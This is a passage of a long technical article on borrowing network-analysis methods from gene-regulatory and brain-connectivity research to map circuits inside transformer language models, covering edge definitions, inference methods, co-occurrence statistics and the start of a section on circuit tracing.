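# Network-analysis methods for mapping circuits inside large neural networks

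## What systems biology lends to the study of neural networks

Network analysis treats a trained neural network as a graph, with its internal parts as nodes and their influences on one another as edges. Researchers study this graph to work out how the model produces its output. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines a model's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Its main object of study is the circuit, a subgraph that carries out a particular computation, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

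Systems biology studies a cell as a set of interacting parts. It has drawn graphs of these interactions since the late 1990s, when instruments that measure thousands of genes at once came into use. Biologists look for groups and recurring patterns in the network, and they disable parts to see what changes. Interpretability researchers now do much the same with large language models, though they took fewer of their methods directly from biology than the similarity suggests.

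### The parts of a transformer

Almost all the models in question are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector it receives but adds to it, so a running total builds up at every position in the text. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both read from the stream and write to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give an update rule that comes down to

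h(k) = h(k−1) + A(k) + M(k)

where h(k) is the stream after layer k, A(k) is what attention adds in that layer and M(k) is what the MLP adds. Apply the rule repeatedly, and the stream at any depth turns out to be the token's original vector plus everything the parts below have written. This is why a graph of contributions makes sense for a transformer at all: the final state splits into a sum, with a term for each part. Strictly, the model also rescales the stream before a part reads it, and researchers usually treat that rescaling as a fixed multiplier for a given input.

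The attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It scores each key against the query, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted sum of the values into the stream. Two heads in different layers can form a circuit. In the best-known example, the induction circuit, one head records at each position which token came just before. The other uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, after one mention of "Ada Lovelace", a second "Ada" leads the model to predict "Lovelace".

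The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons, and a neuron's value on a given token is its activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in total. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

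### Neurons, features and trained dictionaries

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity, which complicates the natural choice of neurons as the nodes of a graph. Under a fairly strict test set by Barez and colleagues, a neuron is polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing its activation alters the model's behaviour on both. The usual explanation is superposition. A model can use more concepts than it has dimensions, so training gives the concepts overlapping directions in the space of activations, and a single neuron takes part in many of them.

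Researchers therefore often look for directions instead. In most circuit work, a feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. (Barez and colleagues use the word more widely, to include curved shapes too.) The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's activations using a few features out of many thousands. In its simplest form, it takes an activation vector x and computes feature strengths f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds x by adding up learned directions, one per feature, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises heavy use of features, so most strengths are zero on any given token. The set of learned directions is called the dictionary.

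A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model got there. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) criticize it for this in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, because its training objective is to reconstruct activations and doesn't account for computation. A transcoder partly addresses this criticism. It takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to imitate that layer's output, again using sparse features, so analysts can substitute it for the layer when they trace a computation.

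Neither tool has made the neuron obsolete. Shilov and colleagues cite work by Arora and co-workers on subject–verb agreement, in which circuits made of plain neurons were as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, and as faithful to the model's behaviour. One task is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is enough to keep the choice between neurons and features open. "Unit" here means any internal part that serves as a node, whether a neuron, attention head or feature.

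### The cell as a graph

A gene is a stretch of DNA that encodes some product, usually a protein. The cell copies the gene into RNA and translates the RNA into protein, a process called gene expression. Some of these proteins, called transcription factors, regulate other genes by binding to DNA near the start of those genes and raising or lowering the rate at which the cell copies them. *Gene regulatory network inference* (Huynh-Thu and Sanguinetti, 2018) gives an example from the bacterium *E. coli*. When oxygen runs out, copies of a protein called FNR join in pairs and bind to DNA, which changes the expression of FNR's target genes. A second regulator, ArcAB, senses oxygen by another mechanism and changes its binding at hundreds of genes. FNR also controls many of these genes, so the bacterium's response to even a single chemical has more than one cause.

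In a gene regulatory network, genes are the nodes, and a directed edge runs from gene A to gene B if A's product raises or lowers the activity of B. The edges matter because the number of genes explains little about an organism's complexity. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, more than a quarter of the human number, and Huynh-Thu and Sanguinetti conclude that the complexity of an organism must lie in how its genes interact.

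Interactions are hard to measure in a live cell, but RNA levels are fairly easy to measure, so biologists often begin with co-expression. They measure the expression of G genes under N conditions, arrange the results in an N × G table, and correlate every pair of columns. The resulting G × G table of correlations is a weighted network. Genes whose expression rises and falls together form a module, a group more strongly correlated with each other than with other genes. A gene of unknown function in a module of known genes probably shares their function. Two genes may correlate only because a third controls both, so recovering the true regulatory edges is a separate and harder problem.

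Researchers can also search the graph for motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur more often than in comparable randomised graphs. A well-known motif is the feedforward loop, in which one gene regulates another both directly and through a third. The set of randomised graphs is the null model, which is used to estimate how often a pattern would occur by chance.

Biologists also use knockouts, in which they disable a gene and observe what the organism can no longer do. The shape of the network may suggest which knockouts will do harm. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* (Mason and Verwoerd, 2008) describes networks in which most nodes have few connections and a few hubs have very many. Removing most of the nodes in such a network hardly affects its connectivity, but targeted removal of the hubs breaks it apart. Biologists have therefore asked whether a gene's central position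 in the network predicts that the organism will die without it.

### Gene for unit, knockout for ablation

The correspondence with neural networks is easy to draw up.

| In a cell | In a neural network | Where the pairing slips |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Unit (neuron, attention head or feature) | The genome fixes the genes; the analyst chooses the kind of unit |
| Expression level | Activation | Expression data often average over many cells; an activation is one exact number for one token |
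| Regulatory edge | Causal influence of one unit on another | Regulation has a physical mechanism behind it; the influence depends on the prompt and on how the analyst measures it |
| Knockout | Ablation, the removal of a unit's contribution during a run | A cell may adapt to a lost gene over time; an ablation lasts for a single run |

Chris Olah, who helped develop the circuits approach on vision models, lists many more analogies in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). One compares polysemanticity to pleiotropy, in which one gene has several unrelated effects. Olah calls the analogies speculative and recommends taking them with a big grain of salt.

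Some of the differences between artificial and biological networks make the artificial ones easier to study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, another of Olah's notes, points out that researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network on as many inputs as they like, with no laboratory work. Biologists have far less complete data. Mason and Verwoerd report that four sets of data on protein interactions in yeast had little overlap, and that biologists often infer the structure of a whole network from a sample of it. Researchers can also switch off exactly the neurons they choose. To test one group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Shilov and colleagues set only those six to zero, out of 86,016 in the same layers, on 8,000 prompts ending in the word "an". They then silenced nearly all the other neurons in those layers and left the six active. A geneticist cannot switch off almost a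 whole genome and watch the remainder work. The results of such exact removals are still hard to interpret, because other parts of a model sometimes make up for the missing one.

Regulatory networks also differ from neural networks in having feedback. Gene products act back on genes, which creates loops, and the network's behaviour unfolds over time. Within one forward pass of a language model (a single run from input to next-token probabilities), information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the graph has no cycles. The model does feed each new token back in as input, but that loop runs through the text, from one pass to the next. Olah found a partial parallel to genetic feedback in a vision model, where the circuit that detects the orientation of dogs' heads resembles a toggle switch. In this genetic motif, two genes suppress each other and each sustains itself. The resemblance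 holds only if the loop is unrolled into successive layers. Recognising it takes some interpretation, and software that counts loops in a gene network would not find it.

Density is also a problem. According to Olah, the classic methods for finding motifs assume very sparse graphs, but the weights of a neural network connect nearly everything in one layer to everything in the next. Researchers have to remove connections from the graph first, and the patterns that remain depend partly on how they do this.

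The most awkward difference is that biologists argue about edges, while interpretability researchers have to argue about nodes as well. Huynh-Thu and Sanguinetti write that nodes in gene network inference universally stand for the expression levels of genes. There is no such agreement for neural networks. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper written for a machine-learning workshop, notes that one transformer yields many possible graphs, depending on the analyst's choice of components, edges and prompts. Using features as nodes does not resolve the disagreement, since the paper cites evidence that sparse autoencoders can give inconsistent results across training runs and may not find any canonical set of units.

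### Where the methods came from

The study of neural networks shares vocabulary with genetics but has borrowed little of its technique. Wang and colleagues' *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) is one of the few explicit cases. The researchers perturb the data, record how the components of a language model respond, and group the components that respond alike. They cite gene co-expression modules as a precedent and, like biologists, call the reasoning "guilt-by-association". They borrow only this reasoning from biology, since the quantity they measure, a susceptibility, comes from statistical physics.

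The work of Shilov and colleagues is more typical. They link neurons that matter to the same predictions, then divide the resulting graph into communities, the network-science term for modules. A geneticist would recognise this approach, but the Leiden algorithm they use to divide the graph comes from general network science, and the precedents they discuss are other interpretability studies.

Much of the rest came from neuroscience. Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to show that a dictionary trained on natural images comes to resemble the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Ablation clearly descends from the study of brain lesions. *A Path Already Walked* proposes borrowing much more, including measures of how hubs connect to each other and how efficiently signals can travel, and the practice of checking each measure against a null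 model. It reports no experiments, so for now these are only ideas to try. Motifs came from more than one field. Olah takes them from Uri Alon's work on transcription networks, while the workshop paper takes them from network science and brain mapping.

The comparison with gene networks can still be useful, since a method can suit a problem wherever it came from. But success in biology is weak evidence that a method will work on language models, because most of the tools weren't designed for biological data.

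### Dissection or general laws

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that AI researchers should borrow life scientists' general approach to discovery, not just their algorithms. They criticise explaining one decision at a time, for instance by highlighting the parts of an input that most affected a classification. They argue that such explanations, however many one collects, never add up to an account of how the whole system works. Without that account, nobody can predict what the system will do in a new situation, and nobody can test every input. Since training gives a network an organisation that its programmers did not plan, they recommend studying it as one would an organism, by breaking a capacity down into sub-functions, assigning each to a part of the system, manipulating the parts to check the assignment, and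 putting the whole back together.

Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this error, and highlighting the label as the influential region would not have explained it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to understand and predict. This is a good example of the value of looking inside a model, but it is weaker support for *network* methods, because the discovery concerned individual neurons and didn't require a graph.

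*Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether further dissection will make neural networks simpler to understand. Sparse autoencoders and related methods produce millions of features that each need interpreting, and these features can combine into an astronomical number of circuits, so the analysis adds to the complexity it was meant to reduce. Physicists found that they could describe a gas with a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, without tracking its molecules. The essay expresses the hope that language models have similar regularities and cites some early signs, including studies in which different networks follow similar paths during training and arrive at representations that a linear map can align. It acknowledges that such principles may not yield anything as directly usable as a circuit.

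A commenter on the essay took that concession further, arguing that people who make models safer mostly intervene locally, by nudging particular activations or reshaping a reward, so a variable is useful to them only if they can steer it easily and predictably. Failures are often local as well. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training, a theory that averages over millions of parameters will miss the failure it should catch. The author replied that the second law of thermodynamics was meant to illustrate a guiding principle, and that the holistic approach should have more recognition alongside circuits without replacing them. The objection seems right for safety work, but it does not address the complaint about the number of features. That complaint is a good reason to want modules and motifs, which describe many units at once while still pointing to particular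 ones.

In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) propose studying neural networks at several levels. They follow the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A map of units and connections describes the physical parts, and He and colleagues doubt that one can infer the problem or the procedure from it. They give the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Neuroscientists have mapped all of its neurons and the connections between them, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

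## Deciding what the nodes and edges are

The wiring map of *C. elegans* shows which neurons connect to which. Two other graphs of the same worm could show which neurons tend to be active together and how silencing one neuron affects another. A language model has at least as many possible graphs, so anyone applying network methods to it first has to choose what counts as a node and what counts as an edge. Much of what the analysis finds depends on this choice.

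### Structural, functional and effective edges

Neuroscientists have names for these kinds of connection. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring. Functional connectivity is a statistical relationship in which two brain regions have an edge if their activity rises and falls together. Effective connectivity is the influence of one element on another. McIntosh (2010) traces the terms "functional" and "effective" to a 1987 paper on recordings from several cells at once, and describes effective connectivity as needing information beyond the correlations, such as the anatomical wiring.

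In a transformer, structural edges come from the weights. No single weight joins two neurons in different layers, since everything passes through the residual stream, but an analyst can still compute the strength of the direct path between them. If the earlier neuron writes a direction d into the stream and the later neuron reads the stream with a weight vector w, that strength is the dot product w · d (ignoring the rescaling), which is the same for every prompt. The analyst gets a functional edge by running the model on many prompts and correlating the two neurons' activations, and an effective edge by changing the first neuron's activation and measuring what happens to the second.

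The three graphs can differ. If w · d is large but the earlier neuron is inactive on every prompt in the study, the structural edge is strong, but there is no functional edge, and ablating the neuron changes nothing. Two neurons in the same MLP layer compute in parallel, so neither can influence the other within a forward pass, yet their activations may correlate almost perfectly because both read the same direction. Similar mismatches occur in brains. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, warn that a functional edge between two regions does not imply a structural one, because many brain states arise from the same anatomy.

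The difference could matter for audits. *A Path Already Walked*, the workshop paper on network neuroscience, considers a model that its developers have fine-tuned, or trained a little further after it was finished. If the fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour but preserves most of the geometry of its weights, an auditor who compares only the weights before and after may miss the change. A graph built from activations or interventions might reveal it. The case is hypothetical, but it is a good reason not to treat the weights as the "real" graph and the other two as approximations.

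### The graph contract

*A Path Already Walked* argues that statements about a model's graph mean little until their author has defined the graph. It uses the term "graph contract" for the list of things the author must specify. The resulting graph is a table of non-negative numbers A(i, j), each giving the strength of unit i's influence on unit j. The paper also sketches a protocol for a first study, which serves as an example of a completed contract.

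| To declare | In the sample protocol |
|---|---|
| Units | Attention heads |
| Edge rule | Held-out patching effects: how much replacing one head's activation changes another part of the computation |
| Signs and direction | Directed edges, with no negative strengths |
| Prompts | One fixed family |
| Null model | Random graphs with the same layer order and the same density of edges between each pair of layers |
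| Behaviour to predict | How much of the model's behaviour patching recovers on held-out cases |

How an analyst treats signs can determine whether an edge exists. Suppose a head raises a neuron's activation by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Averaging the effects gives 0, and so no edge, while averaging their absolute values gives 2, and so an edge. An analyst can also keep separate graphs for promotion and suppression. Direction needs similar care, since some popular statistics apply only to undirected graphs, and software often discards edge directions without warning. If a statistic needs edges that are simply present or absent, the analyst has to set a cut-off, preferably one that gives the same density in all the models being compared. Masuda and colleagues regard such cut-offs as the most common way to turn correlations into a network, and as a source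 of several problems.

The null model can change the result just as easily. One of the statistics on the paper's list is small-worldness, which is high when a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other and yet any two nodes are only a few steps apart. For a connected, undirected graph its formula is

σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

where C measures the clustering, L is the average path length, and the "rand" values are averages over the randomised graphs. Suppose C is 0.3, and path lengths match those in the randomised graphs. If the null model preserves only the number of edges, C_rand might be 0.1, giving σ = 3, which looks like a discovery. If it also preserves the order of the layers, C_rand might come out at 0.3, and σ falls to 1. The clustering was then a by-product of the architecture, which every transformer of that shape shares, trained or not.

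The paper reports no experiments, but it offers eight hypotheses for others to test, each with a condition under which it fails. One is that hubs, meaning highly connected heads, neurons or features, connect to each other more than they would in random graphs where every node keeps its number of edges. This hypothesis fails if the ratio of observed to random connections between hubs is 1 or less, or if the hubs overlap with independently identified important units no more than chance would predict. The proposal's main danger, which the paper acknowledges, is that every clause of the contract is a choice, and a researcher with that many choices can usually find one that gives an interesting answer. The contract makes the choices visible, but it is still unknown whether any graph statistic would then predict a model's behaviour better than a simple count of its important components.

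### A derivative as an edge

*A Path Already Walked* works out one edge rule in detail. Take a set A of upstream units and a set B of downstream units. For a prompt x, the Jacobian J(x) is the table of derivatives that gives how fast each unit in B changes as each unit in A changes. The strength of the edge is

EC(A→B) = average over prompts of ‖J(x)‖²

where ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. If each set contains a single unit, this is the average of one squared derivative.

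The paper's example is a gated neuron, which Llama and many other recent models use in place of the plain kind. A gated neuron takes two readings of the stream, g = p · x and u = q · x, where x is now the vector in the stream and p and q are weight vectors. It passes the first reading through a nonlinear function φ and multiplies the results, so its activation is φ(g)u. If an upstream unit pushes the stream in the direction v, the derivative of the activation is

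φ′(g) u (p · v) + φ(g) (q · v)

and the edge strength is the square of this. The first term is the effect of the push on the gate, and the second is its effect on the value that the gate lets through. Both depend on g and u, so a pair of neurons with fixed weights can have a strong edge on one prompt and none on the next.

The paper calls this measure a proxy because a derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while an intervention makes a finite one, and the two effects can differ completely. Suppose φ is ReLU, the gate's reading g is −1, and an upstream unit contributes −3 to that reading. A tiny change leaves the gate shut, so the derivative is zero and the graph has no edge. But ablating the upstream unit raises g to 2 and opens the gate, which shows that the unit was keeping the neuron off. (With the smoother functions that most current models use, the derivative would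 be small instead of exactly zero.) The opposite error is also possible. If an upstream unit is inactive on a prompt, setting it to zero does nothing, but the derivative can still be large because it measures the effect the unit would have if it became slightly active.

Squaring also discards the sign, so the measure cannot distinguish promotion from suppression. Its advantage is that it takes less computation than probing every pair separately, which requires a number of evaluations proportional to the number of prompts times the number of upstream units times the number of downstream units. Automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives during training, can often supply many of the derivatives at once. The Jacobian is therefore best used as a filter that picks out candidate edges for an analyst to test by intervention, though it will miss some real edges.

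### How biologists infer regulatory edges

Biologists mostly have to work without derivatives or easy interventions. Over about 25 years, they have tried many ways of inferring regulatory edges from tables of gene expression levels.

Correlation is the simplest. Huynh-Thu and Sanguinetti list its weaknesses: it has no direction, it misses relationships that are not linear, and it links genes that merely share a regulator. A small example shows the last problem at work. Let a unit R drive two others, A and B, with

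A = 0.8R + 0.6e₁ and B = 0.8R + 0.6e₂

where R and the noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent with variance 1. A and B each correlate with R at 0.8, and with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which would pass most cut-offs. But A does not appear in the equation for B, so ablating A leaves B unchanged.

Partial correlation removes the false edge. It measures how far A and B still move together after subtracting what R explains in each:

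(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0 / 0.36 = 0

This works only if the analyst has measured R well. Suppose the analyst uses a sparse autoencoder feature as a stand-in for R, and it correlates with the true R at 0.9. A and B then correlate with the stand-in at 0.72, and their partial correlation is 0.25, so the false edge reappears. R may also lie outside the network. Masuda and colleagues point out that genes can correlate because the sampled individuals differed in age or lived at different temperatures, or because of some quirk of the laboratory. Similarly, two neurons might correlate only because both are active on French text and a tenth of the prompts are in French.

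Biologists compute partial correlations for all pairs at once by inverting the covariance matrix, which controls each pair for every other gene. But if two independent units both feed a third, controlling for the third makes them look related. In a transformer, the analyst can avoid this by controlling only for units in earlier layers. The number of pairs is a harder problem, since the 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion of them.

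Mutual information handles relationships that are not linear. For two variables X and Y it is

MI = Σ P(x, y) log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

with the sum running over all pairs of values. It is zero only if X and Y are independent, but like correlation it has no direction and can't by itself tell a direct link from an indirect one. Popular tools add a step for that. ARACNE, for example, relies on the fact that information can only be lost along a chain. If A influences B and B influences C, then A and C cannot share more information than either adjacent pair does, so in each triangle of genes ARACNE treats the weakest link as a candidate for removal.

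Regression methods instead predict each gene from the others. *Inferring Regulatory Networks from Expression Data Using Tree-Based Methods* (Huynh-Thu, Irrthum and colleagues, 2010) introduced the best-known of these, GENIE3, after it had won a contest on simulated data. *dynGENIE3*, a paper on its successor for time series, explains that GENIE3 assumes a gene's level in a given condition is some function of its direct regulators' levels in that condition, plus noise. For each target gene, GENIE3 trains a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree learns from a random resample of the experiments, and at each branch it picks the most useful gene from a small random subset of the candidates. A candidate's score is the total amount by which its branches reduced the variance of the target, and ranking the scores over all the targets gives the network.

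GENIE3 doesn't assume linearity, and its edges point from predictor to target, but that direction doesn't prove causation. In the example above, A is a decent predictor of B. Whenever the random subset leaves out R, the tree will branch on A instead, so A is given some credit for regulating B even though it doesn't. Biologists reduce the problem by allowing only known transcription factors as candidates. The equivalent in a transformer would be to allow only units in earlier layers.

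Other methods model the whole system. A Bayesian network writes the joint probability of all the genes as a product of terms, one for each gene given its parents in the graph. The graph must have no loops, which is a serious limitation for cells but not for a single forward pass. Boolean models treat each gene as on or off and fit a logical rule, such as "on if the first regulator is on and the second is off". Differential-equation models describe change over time, in the simplest case as dx/dt = Ax, where x lists the expression levels and a nonzero entry A(i, j) means that gene j affects the rate of change of gene i. The Inferelator, a widely used tool, replaces the derivative with the difference between successive measurements and fits A by regression, with a penalty that pushes most entries to zero.

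All of these methods can run on observations alone, but biologists also use perturbation data. They knock out a transcription factor, or force the cell to overproduce it, and see which other genes change. The influence must run from the altered gene to the ones that change, though possibly through intermediaries.

### What the DREAM5 comparison found

For years the evidence for each of these methods came mainly from the people who had invented it. DREAM, a series of public contests, tried to fix this. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) analyses the fifth round, in which the organisers gave participants expression data from *E. coli*, baker's yeast, the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and a simulated network, with the gene names hidden. Participants submitted 29 methods, and the organisers added six standard tools. The organisers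 scored the ranked edges against known interactions for every network except that of *S. aureus*, which had too few known interactions. The scores rewarded both precision (the share of predicted edges that are right) and recall (the share of true edges that the method finds).

No method was best on every network. GENIE3 had the best overall score and a method based on analysis of variance came second, but these two led only on the *E. coli* network. Two regression methods did best on the simulated network, and two hybrid methods did best on the yeast network. No family of methods was reliably better than the others, either. The regression methods ranged from third best overall to fourth worst, and several that used the same penalised regression got very different scores because they resampled the data differently. Marbach and colleagues concluded that implementation details mattered more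 than the underlying method.

Each type of method also made characteristic mistakes. Methods based on correlation or mutual information recovered feedforward loops fairly well, but in simple chains, where the first gene acts on the last only through the middle one, they tended to add a false edge from the first to the last. Sparse regression and Bayesian networks did better on chains but worse on loops, because they select regulators that contribute independently, and the regulators in a loop depend on each other. The number of feedforward loops in an inferred network therefore depends partly on the inference method, which is a problem for counting motifs.

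Averaging the methods' rankings worked better overall than using any single method. The organisers ranked each possible edge by its average position across all the submissions. The combined network came first on the simulated data, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, which gave it by far the best overall score. Combining three methods from different families worked better than combining three from the same family. The organisers then tested 53 new *E. coli* edges from the combined network in the laboratory. They triggered each transcription factor with a chemical and checked whether the target gene responded in normal cells but not in cells lacking the factor. The results supported 23 of the 53 (43%).

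Ten of 12 predicted targets passed the test for purR, which regulates a basic process that many conditions affect, but none passed for rhaR, which matters only when the sugar rhamnose is present. No experiment in the data had tested the breakdown of rhamnose. This is similar to studying a language model with prompts that never use a particular circuit, though the parallel isn't exact, since four of seven predictions for a copper-sensing regulator passed even though no experiment had tested copper regulation. On average, the methods did worse on yeast, where the RNA levels of transcription factors and their targets hardly correlate, probably because much of yeast's regulation happens after the RNA stage. Language models are easier to analyze in this respect, because a recorded activation is the same quantity that the next layer takes as input.

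Methods that explicitly used data from knockouts or overproduction were better at finding the targets of the altered factors, and knockouts also helped them get the direction of edges between transcription factors right. But these methods produced more false positives on chains, because a knockout affects indirect targets too.

Later work has not settled the problem. *Evaluating methods of inferring gene regulatory networks highlights their lack of performance* benchmarks methods on single-cell data and finds that they perform poorly. Hegde, Nguyen and Cheng (2025), in *Machine Learning Methods for Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, review 23 methods, 14 of which use deep learning, and still count GENIE3 among the best of the older methods. Skok Gibbs (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, argues that the reference networks used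 for scoring are incomplete and that many methods give a single estimate for each edge with no measure of uncertainty.

### What researchers have tried on language models

No one seems to have published work applying GENIE3, Boolean networks or differential-equation inference to a language model, though similar work may exist under another name. Researchers currently do more of the reverse, using transformers to infer gene networks, and Hegde and colleagues describe several tools for this.

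The gap is fairly reasonable, because biologists have to infer a cell's equations, whereas a transformer's equations are known exactly. The Inferelator tries to fit an equation for the change from one step to the next. The residual stream's update rule has the same form, but its right-hand side is already in the code. Boolean models would discard most of what an activation contains. Statistical inference might still be useful for screening billions of pairs with little compute before ablating a few, but DREAM5 suggests that an analyst who can run perturbations should use them.

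The nearest thing to perturbation data is the work on susceptibilities, the quantity behind *Embryology of a Language Model*. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Structural Inference*. They shift the mixture of text that the model learns from slightly towards, say, computer code, and ask how each attention head would respond. If q is the original distribution of text and q′ is the distribution of code, the shifted distribution is (1 − h)q + hq′ for a small h. The observable for a head is the rise in the model's overall loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. The head's susceptibility is the rate at which the average of this observable changes as h increases from zero.

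Baker and colleagues prove that the susceptibility equals a covariance under the original data, so they do not need to retrain the model for every mixture. They sample many slightly altered copies of the trained weights, favouring copies that still predict well. For each copy, they measure how much the change to the head has hurt predictions overall, and how much worse the copy does on code than on ordinary text. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two measurements. They can also compute it for a single token. A negative value then suggests that the head helps to predict that token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction.

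The model in the study has three million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads, and no MLPs. The susceptibilities form a response matrix with mixtures or tokens as rows and heads as columns, much like a table of gene expression under different treatments. Baker and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of joint variation, and separated the heads of the induction circuit from those that handle common short phrases. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The later paper, *Embryology of a Language Model*, describes this dominant pattern as all the heads moving together, so the differences between heads lie in the small remainder. It used that remainder to find a new structure concerned with counting space tokens, and the overall results were similar in four copies of the model trained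 from different random starts.

A response matrix, however, links heads to kinds of text, not to each other. Any link between two heads has to be inferred from their similar responses, which brings back the problem of the shared regulator. The susceptibility is also a derivative, so it describes responses to small shifts in the data. Baker and colleagues found that it barely correlates with the change in loss after ablating a head. They reasonably take this as a sign that the measure adds something new, but it also makes susceptibilities poor predictors of the results of ablations.

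Other researchers have built functional graphs the way neuroscientists do. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) relates the pattern of functional connections among a model's neurons to how well the model generates text. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for groups of neurons that work together, and finds similar groups across different types of input, mostly in the deeper layers. Masking one such group in GPT-2, 37 neurons out of 9,216, lowered the model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 86.1% to 85.4%. Such a small drop is hard to interpret without knowing what masking 37 randomly chosen neurons would do. Still, masking is a step from functional edges towards effective ones, and most functional graphs need that step before they can count as maps of circuits.

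### Edges from joint appearances

Correlation is a poor basis for drawing edges when units are rarely active, as sparse features are by design. Instead, the analyst can use an attribution method to list the units that contributed noticeably to the output for each prompt, then link pairs that appear on the same lists unusually often. Masuda and colleagues describe such co-occurrence counts as an unnormalised form of correlation. The hard part is normalising them, because two units that each appear on many lists will often appear together by chance.

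In ten million prompts, one neuron might be on the list for 20,000 and another for 30,000. If the two were unrelated, they would be expected to appear together 20,000 × 30,000 / 10,000,000 = 60 times. The chance variation around such a count is about its square root, here 7.7. If they appear together 400 times, the z-score, which measures the excess in units of chance variation, is (400 − 60) / 7.7, or about 44. Pointwise mutual information is instead the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected counts, which is the logarithm in the mutual information formula for the case where both neurons are present. Here it is log₂(400 / 60), or 2.7 bits, which means the pair appears together between six and seven times as often as expected by chance.

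If two rare neurons are each on the list for 500 prompts, they are expected to appear together only 0.025 times, so five joint appearances are enough for a z-score of about 31.

| | Common pair | Rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances of each neuron | 20,000 and 30,000 | 500 and 500 |
| Joint appearances expected | 60 | 0.025 |
| Joint appearances observed | 400 | 5 |
| z-score | 44 | 31 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 2.7 bits | 7.6 bits |
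| Correlation | 0.014 | 0.010 |

The three measures give very different results. Both pairs' correlations fall below any ordinary cut-off, even though 400 joint appearances could not plausibly be chance. Pointwise mutual information is far higher for the rare pair, based on only five prompts. The z-score is higher for the common pair, but it grows with the size of the data. With ten times as many prompts and the same rates, it would rise from 44 to 139, while the other two measures would not change. The same cut-off on z therefore means different things in studies with different numbers of prompts.

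The rare pair's z-score of 31 is also misleading in itself. A z-score is easy to interpret when chance counts follow a bell curve, but counts this low don't. With an expected count of 0.025, the count is almost always zero, and about one time in 40 it is one or more. A single joint appearance already scores 6. If all 105 billion pairs of neurons in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B were this rare and unrelated, about 2.6 billion of them would score at least 6 by luck. The probability of five or more joint appearances is about 8 in 100 billion, so around eight pairs would reach 31 by luck, whereas none would be expected under a bell curve.

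An analyst can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of joint appearances, by using the exact probabilities, or by shuffling the lists many times while preserving how often each neuron appears. None of these helps if the prompts are not independent. Five joint appearances in five copies of the same web page should count as one, and large collections of text contain many near-copies, so the analyst should remove duplicates before counting. An edge that passes all these checks is still a functional one. The 400 joint appearances of the common pair may all be due to a third unit that drives both neurons, which the analyst can test by ablating one of the pair and seeing whether the other changes.

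## Tracing the network behind a single output

Circuit tracing examines a single output token from a single prompt, whereas counting joint appearances takes millions of prompts. Tracing works backwards from that token through the model to find which units contributed to it and by what routes. The result is an attribution graph, a directed, weighted graph of these contributions.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model from October 2024. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a software library that draws the same kind of graph for open models, so other groups could try the method.

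### Building a copy that can be traced

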